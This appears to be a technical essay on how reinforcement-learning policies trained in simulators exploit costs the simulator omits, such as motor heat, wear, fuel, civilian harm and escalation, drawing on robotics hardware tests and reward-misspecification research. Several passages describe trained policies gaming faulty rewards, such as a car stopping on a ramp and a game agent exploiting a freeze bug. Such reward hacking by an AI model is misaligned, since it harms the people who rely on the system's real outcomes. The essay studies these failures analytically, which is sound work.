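# Evaluating whether policies trained in simulation carry the simulator's missing costs into reality

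## What costs do simulators leave out?

A simulator is a computer program that calculates how some part of the world would respond to an action, such as how a legged robot's body moves when its motors push or how a fighter aircraft turns when its control surfaces deflect. Engineers use simulators to train a *policy*, the rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. Today that rule is usually a neural network. At every step, the simulator returns a number called the *reward*, which represents how well the task is going. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, runs the policy repeatedly and adjusts it to increase the total reward.

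Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of robots trained this way, write the goal as finding the policy π with the highest expected return. In slightly simplified notation:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action, R is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An effect that never changes R, immediately or later, does not affect which policy scores highest.

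Engineers train policies in simulation partly to avoid wear on the real machine, but simulators typically leave that wear out. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) puts the requirement for a stable two-legged gait at tens of millions of interactions. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous running, with worn parts, bad falls and somebody standing by to reset the robot. Simulators also run faster than real time. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, timed their air-combat simulator at 104 simulated seconds per real second for a one-against-one fight.

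*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a car rewarded for progress towards its destination may learn to accelerate hard and jerkily if the designers forgot about passengers. The paper also lists fuel, vehicle wear, pedestrians, people in other cars and pollution among the things a drive's score might count. A policy trained in a simulator that scores only progress can arrive on time every day without being penalised for fuel use, tyre wear or passenger discomfort.

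A *missing cost* is a real harm or expense that the simulator neither penalizes in its reward nor enforces in its physics. If a simulated motor shuts down when it overheats, the policy loses the reward it would have earned afterwards, so it learns to run cooler even without a heat penalty. The cost is missing only if the simulator doesn't model the motor's temperature, or if the temperature has no effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the general idea its usual wording, that an objective covering one aspect of an environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. The standard example, repeated in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), is a robot that is rewarded for moving a box but has no reason to avoid the vase in its path.

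### Missing costs and the rest of the reality gap

The *reality gap* is any difference between a simulator and the real world that changes how a policy performs. Aljalbout and colleagues trace it to four sources. In dynamics, simulators treat robot bodies as rigid, while real links bend. In sensing, they add simple random noise, while a real depth camera's errors depend on distance and surface. In actuation, simulated motors deliver torque instantly, while real ones lag. The fourth source, system design, includes dropped messages and safety mechanisms that exist only on the real robot.

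The survey lists wear, heat, batteries and people among the things simulators neglect or simplify. Simulators leave out batteries because their behaviour is "very nonlinear and history-dependent": voltage falls with load and varies with temperature and age. Simulated people follow predefined motion patterns because real human motion is hard to compute, and a policy may learn to exploit the difference. The survey mostly discusses how these effects act on the policy. For example, a sagging battery supplies less torque than the commanded motion needs, and a worn joint vibrates. A missing cost, by contrast, is the policy's effect on the battery, the joint or the person.

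Aljalbout and colleagues define the *performance gap* as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the absolute difference between a policy's returns in the simulator and in the world, using the same reward for both. If a gait tracks the commanded speed equally well in both but ruins the real robot's gearbox, the two returns match until the gearbox fails. Until then the performance gap is zero, and by this measure the transfer is perfect. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) allows any evaluation metric in place of the reward, but requires evaluators to apply it identically in the simulator and the world, and gearbox wear can't be measured in a simulator without a wear model.

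The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) comes closer to describing missing costs with its "objective gap", which it lists alongside gaps in dynamics, observation and the range of situations covered. An objective gap exists when success in simulation is not success in reality. The monograph's example is a simulator that counts a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. Da and colleagues suggest that such errors arise because researchers design rewards around the simulator they have, and so leave out real-world cases that it lacks. To diagnose the gap, *Physical AI* recommends auditing the simulator's definition of success against physical outcomes. To fix it, the monograph recommends redefining success and reward and relabelling the data. This works well for the loose part. But if the arm seats a part firmly by pushing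 hard enough to shorten the arm's own life, the result would pass the same audit unless the auditor had included the arm's condition among the outcomes.

### Five costs and why designers omit them

| Missing cost | Who bears it | How soon it shows | Why simulators omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and wear | The machine's owner | Heat in minutes, wear over a working life | Computing time; physics that depends on history; short training episodes |
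| Airframe stress | The fleet's operator and later crews | Over thousands of flight hours | Poor data on how flying style affects fatigue; confidential aircraft models |
| Fuel | The operator and its supply chain | Within one flight, or over a campaign | Planners assume the supply |
| Collateral damage | People outside the fight | At once for them; late or never in the operator's accounts | Designers narrow the scenario; no agreed price |
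| Escalation | Populations on every side | After the engagement is over | Almost no data; no agreed price |

Airframe fatigue builds up over years of flying, while a simulated dogfight lasts minutes. Metal structures crack under repeated loading, and the F-16's makers designed it for 8,000 flight hours and 5,754 sorties, according to the Dutch journal Militaire Spectator. Even on real aircraft, fatigue has been tracked poorly. *Advanced aircraft service life monitoring method via flight-by-flight load spectra* found that the tracking method then in use for one F-16 variant did not properly represent how changes in the severity of flying affect fatigue life. A designer who wanted to penalize a policy for each hard turn would therefore have had trouble deciding how large the penalty should be.

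Secrecy makes this worse, though there is little evidence that it is a cause. *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the open-source flight simulator JSBSim but kept its aircraft model confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the model left out any costs.

When a reward function is public, anyone can see what it leaves out. Sun and Tan's reward components cover geometry, distance, altitude, speed, missile launches and outcomes, evasion, survival, tactical advantage, and winning or losing. They also penalize duplicate launches, which waste missiles. None covers fuel, airframe stress, bystanders or escalation, although users can add their own terms.

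Most of the evidence on the costs of war beyond the single aircraft comes from wargames, in which players act out a conflict under set rules. These games did not train policies, but a training environment built from one would start with the same omissions. Wright, an Air Force insider, writes in *Air Force Helps Incorporate Operational Energy Into Wargaming* that military planning over recent decades often took fuel for granted. He reports that before 2017 the service's Global Engagement wargames largely ignored the fuel flows that keep bases running.

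Some wargames leave out civilians deliberately. Lieutenant Colonel Erik Davis describes, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Multi-Dimensional Modeling for Irregular Warfare*, a game about an invasion in the Indo-Pacific whose organisers removed the civilian population so that players could concentrate on large-scale combat. He adds that US Army modelling tends to convert human effects into hardware terms: an effective information campaign might enter the model as tank rounds that are 16% more effective. RAND's *Integrating Intermediate Force Capabilities into Wargames* also observes that many US defence games concentrate on conventional, high-intensity conflict. Designers can choose to include civilian harm. CNA's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in a Large Scale Contingency Operation Wargame* (2026), also set in the Indo-Pacific, took players through six vignettes on the subject.

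Escalation is harder to model, because even designers who wanted to include it would lack the data. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) blames a "dearth of reliable data", because a war between the United States and China has never happened and every political incentive in the game is therefore an assumption. He argues that games built for military questions can treat politics as a backdrop, but that the same games mislead when analysts use them to study escalation. In *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues similarly suggest that national-security scenarios in general may be too complex to model from first principles.

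Some reasons for leaving costs out apply to all five. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) names designer error, sources of value that are hard to measure, and high engineering cost. Computing time is also limited. Sun and Tan's simulator slows from 104 times real time to about 22 times when the fight grows to ten aircraft a side, and extra physics would need time on the same processor. There is also a respectable argument for leaving out real-world constraints. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper on humanoid robots, Morgenstein (2026) argues that loading a simulator with them can hamper the exploration by which a policy learns. Knox and colleagues discuss a similar worry that a car penalized heavily for every collision may learn to stay parked.

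Simulators also leave out some costs because people have not agreed how to weigh them, a problem that more computing power does not solve. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and they found no research on how to measure whether a reward reflects such people's interests. *Be Considerate* (2021) treats side effects as externalities, costs that fall on others, and notes that one party's harm may be another's benefit. Such harm is also harder to detect. An operator who pays for burnt-out motors will eventually notice the problem, but maintenance logs do not record harm to bystanders.

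### Exploits that fail and exploits that carry over

An *exploit* is behaviour that scores well because of something the simulator gets wrong or leaves out. Many exploits stop working in reality. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt a simulator as neural networks trained on 10,000 rows of recorded walking with no falls. In the networks' simulations, the robot fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. When the same policies were run in physics, it fell in all 80 episodes, a failure that is obvious without any special method.

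Checks run in simulation catch some of these failures before any hardware is at risk. *Physical AI* describes policies that learn to exploit numerical artefacts, such as objects that pass slightly through each other or contacts that stick when they should slide. As a safeguard, it proposes replaying a sample of successful runs with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discarding any behaviour that no longer succeeds.

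The check can miss an omitted cost because it assumes that the simulator's error will make the policy fail at its task. A hard-driven gait may rely on no false physics, and so work at any time step and on the real robot, even though the simulator left out the strain on the motors. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained policies in 20-second episodes. The policy trained without a temperature reward walked on hardware for about seven minutes before a knee motor overheated, so it would have passed a one-minute trial that scored only speed.

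*Carry-over* occurs when behaviour that incurs a missing cost persists in the real world. Such behaviour is *simulator-only* in a moral or economic sense, because it would be acceptable only if the simulator counted every cost. Whether an exploit fails or carries over depends partly on the test. An exploit that causes overheating fails after seven minutes, one that causes metal fatigue fails after years, and one that harms outsiders may never fail if the test score doesn't count that harm.

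Ordinary development probably leaves behind the exploits that are harder to see. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in published work on self-driving cars, and they suspect that trial and error is the reason. All eight teams that described their process had tuned the reward by hand until the policy behaved satisfactorily. A designer working this way will fix the reward if the car drives in circles, but will see nothing to fix if the car arrives while incurring a cost that the simulator leaves out. A clean record in testing is therefore weaker evidence about missing costs than about visible failures.

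### What an evaluator has to establish

To claim that a policy has carried a missing cost out of its simulator, an evaluator must show that the policy's behaviour incurs the cost, that training without the cost encouraged this behaviour, and that the behaviour persists outside the simulator.

Establishing the cost requires measuring it and comparing the result with that of a *reference policy*, which can be a human, a scripted controller or another trained policy on the same task. The measurement is often of a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the real cost, such as squared torque for motor heat or load factor (lift divided by weight) for airframe stress. Some motor heat is unavoidable in walking, as is some wing loading in turning, so the relevant quantity is the excess over the reference policy.

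Evaluators are most likely to assume, without testing it, that training produced the suspect behaviour because of the missing cost. In a test from Knox and colleagues, the evaluator takes a recorded run τ that contains the behaviour, constructs a run τ′ that differs as little as possible but lacks it, and computes the total reward G for each. If G(τ) > G(τ′), the reward favoured the behaviour. They made a similar comparison for nine published driving rewards, between a trip that ends in a crash halfway and a car that never leaves its parking space, and the crash scored higher under seven of them. When a cost is missing, the two totals may also be equal, G(τ) = G(τ′). The reward then favoured neither run, and the behaviour may be an accident of training that would not recur if the policy were trained again. An evaluator can also retrain the policy with the cost included in the reward and see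 whether the behaviour goes away.

Showing that a policy carries a simulator's missing costs into reality requires evidence from real machines, because they have protections that simulators lack. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most motor drivers enforce hard limits on current and voltage, and laboratories commonly put virtual walls around a robot. A policy that demands ruinous torque in simulation may not get it on the hardware. The robot then avoids the damage but moves less well than expected in the test.

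## Why does training exploit a cost that is not charged?

Training ranks policies by their simulated return. To see what a missing cost does to that ranking, suppose that a simulator has exactly the right physics and a single fault: it leaves out a cost c(s, a), never negative, which a policy incurs by taking action a in state s. With that cost counted, the policy's return in the real world is

J_true(π) = J_sim(π) − λ C(π), where C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

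C(π) is the expected discounted sum of the missing cost along the policy's own runs, and λ is the price of one unit of it, in units of reward. (J_true differs from the J_real in the performance gap, which applies the simulator's incomplete reward to real runs.)

A policy's cost, C(π), depends on the states it visits and the actions it takes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) writes a return as the average reward over all states and actions, weighted by how often the policy visits each. C(π) can be written the same way, with cost in place of reward. An engineer who measures motor strain under a policy that walks cautiously therefore learns little about the strain a running policy would cause, because the running policy spends its time in states the walking policy rarely reaches.

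### What perfect physics leaves uncorrected

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far a simulator can misjudge a policy. If the simulator gets each step's reward and each step's next-state probabilities nearly right, then the policy's total return in the simulator is close to its return in the world. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version for rewards between 0 and 1:

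|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's return in the world and V̂ is its return in the simulator, from the same starting state. ε_R is the largest error in one step's expected reward. ε_T is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states.

Perfect physics sets ε_T to zero, which removes the second term and leaves only the first, ε_R / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and an uncharged cost of 0.3 per step can inflate a policy's return by 30. Lobel and Parr prove a bound that is much tighter when the physics is bad. For ε_T = 0.02 and no reward error, it lowers the limit from 99 to about 50. But when the physics is perfect, their bound also reduces to ε_R / (1 − γ). Improving the physics engine therefore doesn't reduce this part of the error unless it also makes the cost affect the reward.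 Da and colleagues accordingly list the reward gap separately from gaps in observation, action and physics.

Safety methods can miss this term too. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, bound the difference between a policy's simulated and real costs using only errors in the dynamics and in the starting state. They assume that the simulator and the world share the same cost function. For a simulator with perfect physics and no wear model, their formula would put the gap at zero. (Their deployment test is less exposed, because it uses costs recorded on the real system.)

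The lemma treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but training does not. Let π* be the policy that is really best and π̂ the one that scores highest in the simulator. Lobel and Parr split the loss from deploying π̂ instead of π* into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest simulated score. Any loss must therefore come from the simulator scoring the best policy too low or scoring π̂ too high. If the simulator's only error is a missing cost, it never scores a policy too low, so the whole loss comes from scoring π̂ too high.

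This is why an optimistic simulator is more dangerous than a pessimistic one. Training in an optimistic simulator favours the behaviour it overrates, and the owner finds out after deployment. The learned walking simulators that almost never predicted a fall were optimistic in this sense. With a pessimistic simulator, a good policy may be rejected, which is a real loss, but the selected policy will perform at least as well as its score.

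### Three policies and a break-even price

The following numbers are invented, purely for illustration. Three policies do the same task, and the simulator sees only the first column.

| Policy | Score in simulation | Units of missing cost | Real worth at a price of 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 97 | 85 | 70 |
| B | 96 | 10 | 95 | 91 | 86 |
| C | 90 | 2 | 89.8 | 89 | 88 |

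If each unit of cost is charged at 1 point, the ranking reverses, with C worth 88, B 86 and A 70. Deploying A instead of C then loses 18 points, because A scores 10 points higher but incurs 28 more units of cost.

The reversal depends on the price. Two policies are equally good at the break-even price, which is the difference in their scores divided by the difference in their costs:

λ* = [J_sim(A) − J_sim(B)] / [C(A) − C(B)] = 4 / 20 = 0.2

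A is the best choice only if the weight on gearbox wear is below 0.2. The same calculation for B and C gives 6 / 8 = 0.75, so B is best between 0.2 and 0.75, and C is best above 0.75. An engineer who doesn't know the exact weight may still be confident that it exceeds 0.2, which is enough to reject A.

The missing cost matters more when scores in the simulator are nearly tied. If B had scored 99.9, the break-even price between A and B would fall to 0.005. B would then be the better choice for anyone who cared even slightly about the gearbox, but training in the simulator would still select A.

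### By-products and purchases

A policy can incur a missing cost for two reasons. The first is *indifference*, where incurring the cost does not change the simulator's score, so chance decides whether the policy incurs it. The second is *active selection*, where incurring the cost raises the score, so training favours it for as long as more cost brings more reward. For example, A incurs 20 more units of the cost than B, and each extra unit adds 0.2 points to its score.

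Comparing two nearly identical runs, as Knox and colleagues do, gives a first indication of whether incurring the cost raises the score, since equal totals suggest that it doesn't. The other test, retraining with the cost included, is more precise if the charge starts very small. If the cost was a by-product, the break-even charge is zero, and a well-trained policy should give up the behaviour without losing score. If incurring the cost raised the score, the behaviour should persist until the charge cancels that gain, and the score should fall when the policy gives it up.

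Repeating the training with different random seeds also helps show whether a policy incurs an uncharged cost as a by-product or because doing so raises its reward. A by-product should vary between runs, while a cost that comes with higher reward should appear in most of them and grow as training gets more effective. This evidence is weaker, because a consistent bias in the algorithm could produce the same by-product every time.

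### Choosing the best of many candidates

Training compares a huge number of candidate policies and favors those that score highest, which causes overestimates even when the simulator's errors average zero. Suppose two policies are both worth 90, and the simulator misjudges each independently by 5 points, up or down with equal chance. At least one of them scores 95 three times in four, so the higher of the two scores averages 92.5, which is 2.5 points more than either policy is worth.

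Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect *simulation optimisation bias*. They define it for training on n simulators whose physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction, come from random draws:

b = E_ξ[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E_ξ[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, and Ĵₙ is its average return over the n sampled simulators. The first term is the best score training can find on those simulators, and the second is the best any policy could achieve across all simulators. On average, the first is at least as large as the second, because choosing the highest score favors lucky errors as well as real quality.

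They also tested policies on two real machines, running 40 trials per policy on a plate that centres a ball and 10 on a cart that keeps a pole upright. Policies trained on a single nominal model solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they succeeded in two of the ball trials and none of the cart trials. Policies trained with *domain randomisation*, meaning across many randomly varied simulators, worked in most cases.

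Using more simulators reduces the bias on average, but only for a real machine that resembles a draw from the same distribution as the simulators. Averaging over them partly cancels their errors in mass and friction, but it won't reveal motor wear if they all leave it out.

Training may also favor policies that exploit a simulator's inaccuracies. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues) cites a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena the simulator models poorly. If the phenomenon is motor wear, such a solution can carry over to the robot.

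How badly selection goes wrong depends on which quantity produces the extreme scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They analysed the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, and proved that the outcome depends on the discrepancy's tail, meaning how common very large values are. Further optimisation either does nothing for the goal (the weak case) or harms it (the strong case). For a missing cost, the measure is the simulated score, the goal is real worth, and the discrepancy is λC(π).

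*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extended the analysis to goals and discrepancies that depend on each other, as score and cost usually do, and added a benign case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy. By this reasoning, hard selection is less worrying for a cost with a natural ceiling, such as the price of a replacement motor, than for escalation, whose worst outcomes have no such limit.

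### When leaving something out must end badly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, an influential theoretical paper from the early 2020s by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, models an objective that omits part of what its designers value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already compared such objectives with business contracts, which are also routinely incomplete.

In the model, L attributes describe the world, and a person wants more of each. The robot's objective includes only J of them, with J < L. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so a constraint function that rises with every attribute must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually until its objective is as high as it can get.

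The first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the objective omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. Optimization therefore actively selects for lowering the omitted attributes.

An attribute can reach its minimum without causing disaster. The second theorem gives the conditions for disaster: the person's utility falls below any given level if some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. In the paper's example, a content recommender serves four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the designers put any two of these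 in the objective, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point.

The result depends on assumptions that robot simulators often break. A motor's remaining life can't go below zero, so the loss is limited. Training also stops after a finite budget, perhaps while the real return is still rising. And lowering an attribute that the reward omits may not free anything the robot can use. For example, damaging the paintwork doesn't make the robot faster.

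Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two remedies. If the robot holds constant every attribute that its objective omits, any gain in the objective is a real gain. Small gains are also real if the robot doesn't waste resources and its objective covers the attributes that matter most at the margin, but the designers must then revise the objective before the robot moves too far. Both remedies are hard to apply to a cost that nobody has noticed.

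### Experiments with omitted terms

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the idea in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, trained policies on each, and scored them on a fuller reward that training never used. They varied the strength of optimisation by changing the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

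The true reward fell under five of the nine faulty rewards. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly at some network size, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. One traffic reward used average speed instead of average commuting time. With small networks, an automated car learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. With larger ones, it learned to stop on the ramp, which left its passengers stuck but let the more numerous cars on the highway go faster. An evaluator who tested only small networks would have missed this failure.

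Two of the nine rewards left out a cost, and both led to harm by the paper's measure. The pandemic reward included infections and the severity of restrictions, but not the political cost of restricting people before they could see an outbreak. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average severity low. The insulin reward included health risk but not money. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but the treatment cost more than it saved. An emergency visit was priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units.

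Whether this counts as harm depends on whose costs the true reward includes. Pan and colleagues took the position of a patient short of money. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed this in the same kind of insulin simulator, making health the true reward and using a proxy that emphasised saving money on insulin. A public-health official might prefer the pandemic policy that Pan and colleagues marked as a failure.

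A good correlation between the faulty and true rewards before training gave little protection. Pan and colleagues compared the two over 30 runs per policy, early in training and at its best point, and found that they were still positively correlated in most cases where the true reward fell. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that this can happen because designers choose a proxy that tracks the true reward over the behaviour they have in mind, and training then moves the policy to states where the proxy no longer tracks it. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so data on human driving contains almost no evidence of the harm this causes.

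They measured the damage in their own experiments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where values closer to zero are better. The reference policy is an ordinary controller for the task.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the faulty reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
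| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three tasks, training on the faulty reward gave much worse results than not training at all. Adding a penalty for visiting states that are rare under the reference policy removed most of the damage. But the tasks were simulations, and the researchers wrote both rewards and chose faults they expected to matter. The results show that a missing term can do great harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

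In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring how often this happens by generating tasks and rewards at random. The true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, a pattern they call "common (albeit not universal)". The tasks were small, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares, and the errors were random rather than omitted costs, so the figure doesn't apply to robots.

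Their explanation is geometric. The set of things a policy can do forms a many-sided solid, the reward sets a direction in it, and the best policy is at the corner farthest in that direction. As the faulty reward turns away from the true one, the best corner stays the same until the angle passes a threshold, then jumps to another. The three invented policies show the same pattern. As the missing cost rises from 0 to 1, the best choice jumps from A to B at 0.2 and from B to C at 0.75. A missing cost below the first threshold therefore leaves the simulator's choice correct.

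### When the argument fails

If a cost is unrelated to the score, training doesn't systematically make a policy more or less likely to incur it. The cost may still be serious, as with the vase in the box-moving robot's path. But a better-trained policy should not be expected to break more vases than a worse one, so the simulator's ranking doesn't systematically favour more harmful policies.

The argument also fails when efficient behaviour happens to incur little of the missing cost. If policy A had incurred 1 unit of missing cost instead of 30, it would be the right choice at every price. A delivery vehicle rewarded only for early arrival will learn to take the shorter route, which also saves fuel. Once the route can't get any shorter, the vehicle can arrive earlier only by driving faster, so the same reward then increases fuel use.

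Riverraid provided a measured case. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, lived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so the true reward rose as well. (Some policies instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran on, an exploit that no real aircraft could repeat.)

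Three of the other faulty rewards also did no harm as networks grew. All three kept every term but gave one too little weight, which is a milder fault than leaving it out. Even then, the result depended on how the researchers increased the optimisation. One of the three underweighted smooth flying in Riverraid. When Pan and colleagues trained a policy on a reward with that fault for longer, instead of enlarging its network, the true reward rose at first and then declined.

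## Do robots trained without heat or wear damage themselves?

Heat is the easiest of the simulator's omissions to test on a real robot, because it builds up within minutes and the robot's sensors record it. In four hardware comparisons published since December 2025, a policy trained without a temperature term overheated a motor, while a policy that took temperature into account kept going. The robot's protection or the experimenters ended the overheated runs, so these tests show lost endurance rather than burnt-out motors. Evidence that learned policies break parts is more limited and comes mainly from robot football, and there is almost no evidence on slow wear.

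### How walking heats a motor

An electric motor produces torque by passing current through a winding, a coil of copper wire. The wire resists the current and turns part of the electrical power into heat. Qian and colleagues start from a standard equation for the temperature T of a single motor:

C dT/dt = I²R_w − (T − T_E) / R_th

I is the current, R_w is the winding's electrical resistance and T_E is the temperature of the surroundings. C is the heat needed to warm the motor by one degree, and R_th measures how well the motor is insulated. The first term on the right is heating and the second is cooling. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heating. The current heats the motor even when it is only holding a load still.

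If the robot keeps up one gait, each motor's temperature settles after tens of minutes at T_E + R_th I²R_w, where heating and cooling balance. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the Unitree Go2, a small commercial four-legged robot. An extra 10 watts of heating in one motor raises its temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by roughly 20 degrees once the temperature settles.

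Qian and colleagues trained in 20-second episodes. If every episode that short started with cool motors, the motors would hardly ever overheat during training, even in a simulator with a perfect thermal model and an automatic cut-out. So besides modeling heat, the designer has to start some episodes with hot motors or penalize the policy for generating heat even before it builds up.

### A quadruped that stopped after seven minutes

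Qian and colleagues did both. They added a thermal model of the whole Unitree A1, another small quadruped, to the simulator. The model has 14 nodes: the 12 leg motors, the onboard computer and the surrounding air. Neighbouring nodes exchange heat, because the motors sit close together. The model updated the temperatures 50 times a second, using each motor's root-mean-square torque (the square root of the average squared torque) as a stand-in for current. Some episodes started with motors up to 10 °C above a 60 °C limit. The team also added payloads of up to 4 kg and constant pushes, since an unloaded robot rarely overheats.

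The policy received the motor temperatures as inputs, and the reward penalised it whenever a motor violated this condition:

−dT/dt + γ(T_max − T) ≥ 0

T_max is the 60 °C limit and γ is a positive constant. Below the limit, a motor may warm, but the allowed rate falls as it nears the limit. At the limit it must stop warming, and above the limit it must cool. The penalty depends mainly on the rate of temperature change, which responds immediately to the policy's actions, whereas the temperature itself barely changes within an episode.

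The baseline policy was trained without this penalty. Its remaining reward terms cover commanded speed and turning, posture, foot height, smooth movement and not falling. None of them penalizes torque or energy use, so little in the baseline's training discouraged generating heat.

Under each policy, the real robot carried 3 kg over flat ground outdoors at a commanded 1 m/s. It stopped after about 7 minutes with the baseline policy, when the front-left knee motor overheated. With the temperature-aware policy, it walked for more than 26 minutes and every motor stayed below 60 °C. That run ended because the battery ran out, so the motors might have lasted longer.

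This is close to the ideal test of carry-over. The team measured heat directly on a real robot, and the excess went away when they retrained the policy with a temperature penalty. The comparison isolates the effect of that penalty.

The main weakness is that the team could not match the motors' starting temperatures outdoors. A cooler start might have let the baseline run several minutes longer, but it would not have changed whether the gait eventually overheated the motors, because the temperature at which a motor settles does not depend on where it started. A difference in the weather would matter more, because the settled temperature rises by one degree for every degree the air warms. The study also reports no repeat runs and no retraining with other random seeds, so the exact ratio between 7 and 26 minutes deserves little weight.

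To find out how the temperature-aware policy stayed cool, Qian and colleagues ran both policies in simulation with an extra 4 kg on one side of the robot's body. Under the temperature-aware policy, the robot held its body higher and stepped more often. Its feet pushed on the ground about as hard as under the other policy, but its joints needed much less torque, because the same torque produced more upward force in this posture. Similarly, people find it easier to stand with straight knees than in a half-squat.

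On flat ground, the baseline's extra heat looks mostly like a by-product that added little reward, since the cooler gait followed speed commands about as well. On harder terrain, running hotter seems to have helped. Qian and colleagues report that their policy moves cautiously even when its motors are cool, which hinders it on slopes and stairs. The same group met this problem again in a follow-up, *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). When they fine-tuned a single policy on rough terrain with a temperature penalty, its speed tracking collapsed and the robot ended up standing still.

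### Tests on other robots

For their main experiment, Wan and colleagues kept the original walking policy fixed and trained a second network to correct its commands as the motors warmed. They sent an A1 with a 3 kg load along a 650 m outdoor route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. The walking policy alone overheated the front-left knee motor in about 5 minutes, less than halfway along the route. With the correction, the robot finished in about 13 minutes and no motor reached 50 °C. The result agrees with the earlier study, which is reassuring, but both studies came from the same laboratory and used the same type of robot.

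Ségas and colleagues provide independent support, and they started every run with the motors at room temperature. Their Go2 carried 5 kg for 19 minutes under a learned baseline and for 174 minutes under a temperature-aware policy, although the second run took place in a room 4 °C warmer. (They changed several reward terms between the two policies, so the test isolates the heat charge less cleanly.)

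The fastest overheating occurred in a Disney robot, an 89 cm walking version of the animated snowman Olaf with a heavy head on a slim neck wrapped in costume fabric (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *Olaf*). In the test, the robot looked up and slowly turned its head. With a policy trained without a thermal reward, a neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to protect the motor. With a policy trained with the reward, the robot repeated the motion for an hour and the motor settled at about 77 °C, just under its 80 °C limit.

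The Olaf reward already included a small penalty on squared torque, so the policy had some incentive to limit heat. But the reward also encouraged the policy to hold the head where the animators had put it, which needed a lot of torque. Near the temperature limit, the temperature-aware policy let the head drop towards a more level position and followed the animation less exactly. In this case, the torque that produced the heat was clearly earning reward. A hand-written controller that followed the animation equally closely would probably have overheated the neck too, so the problem seems to come more from the task than from habits peculiar to learned policies.

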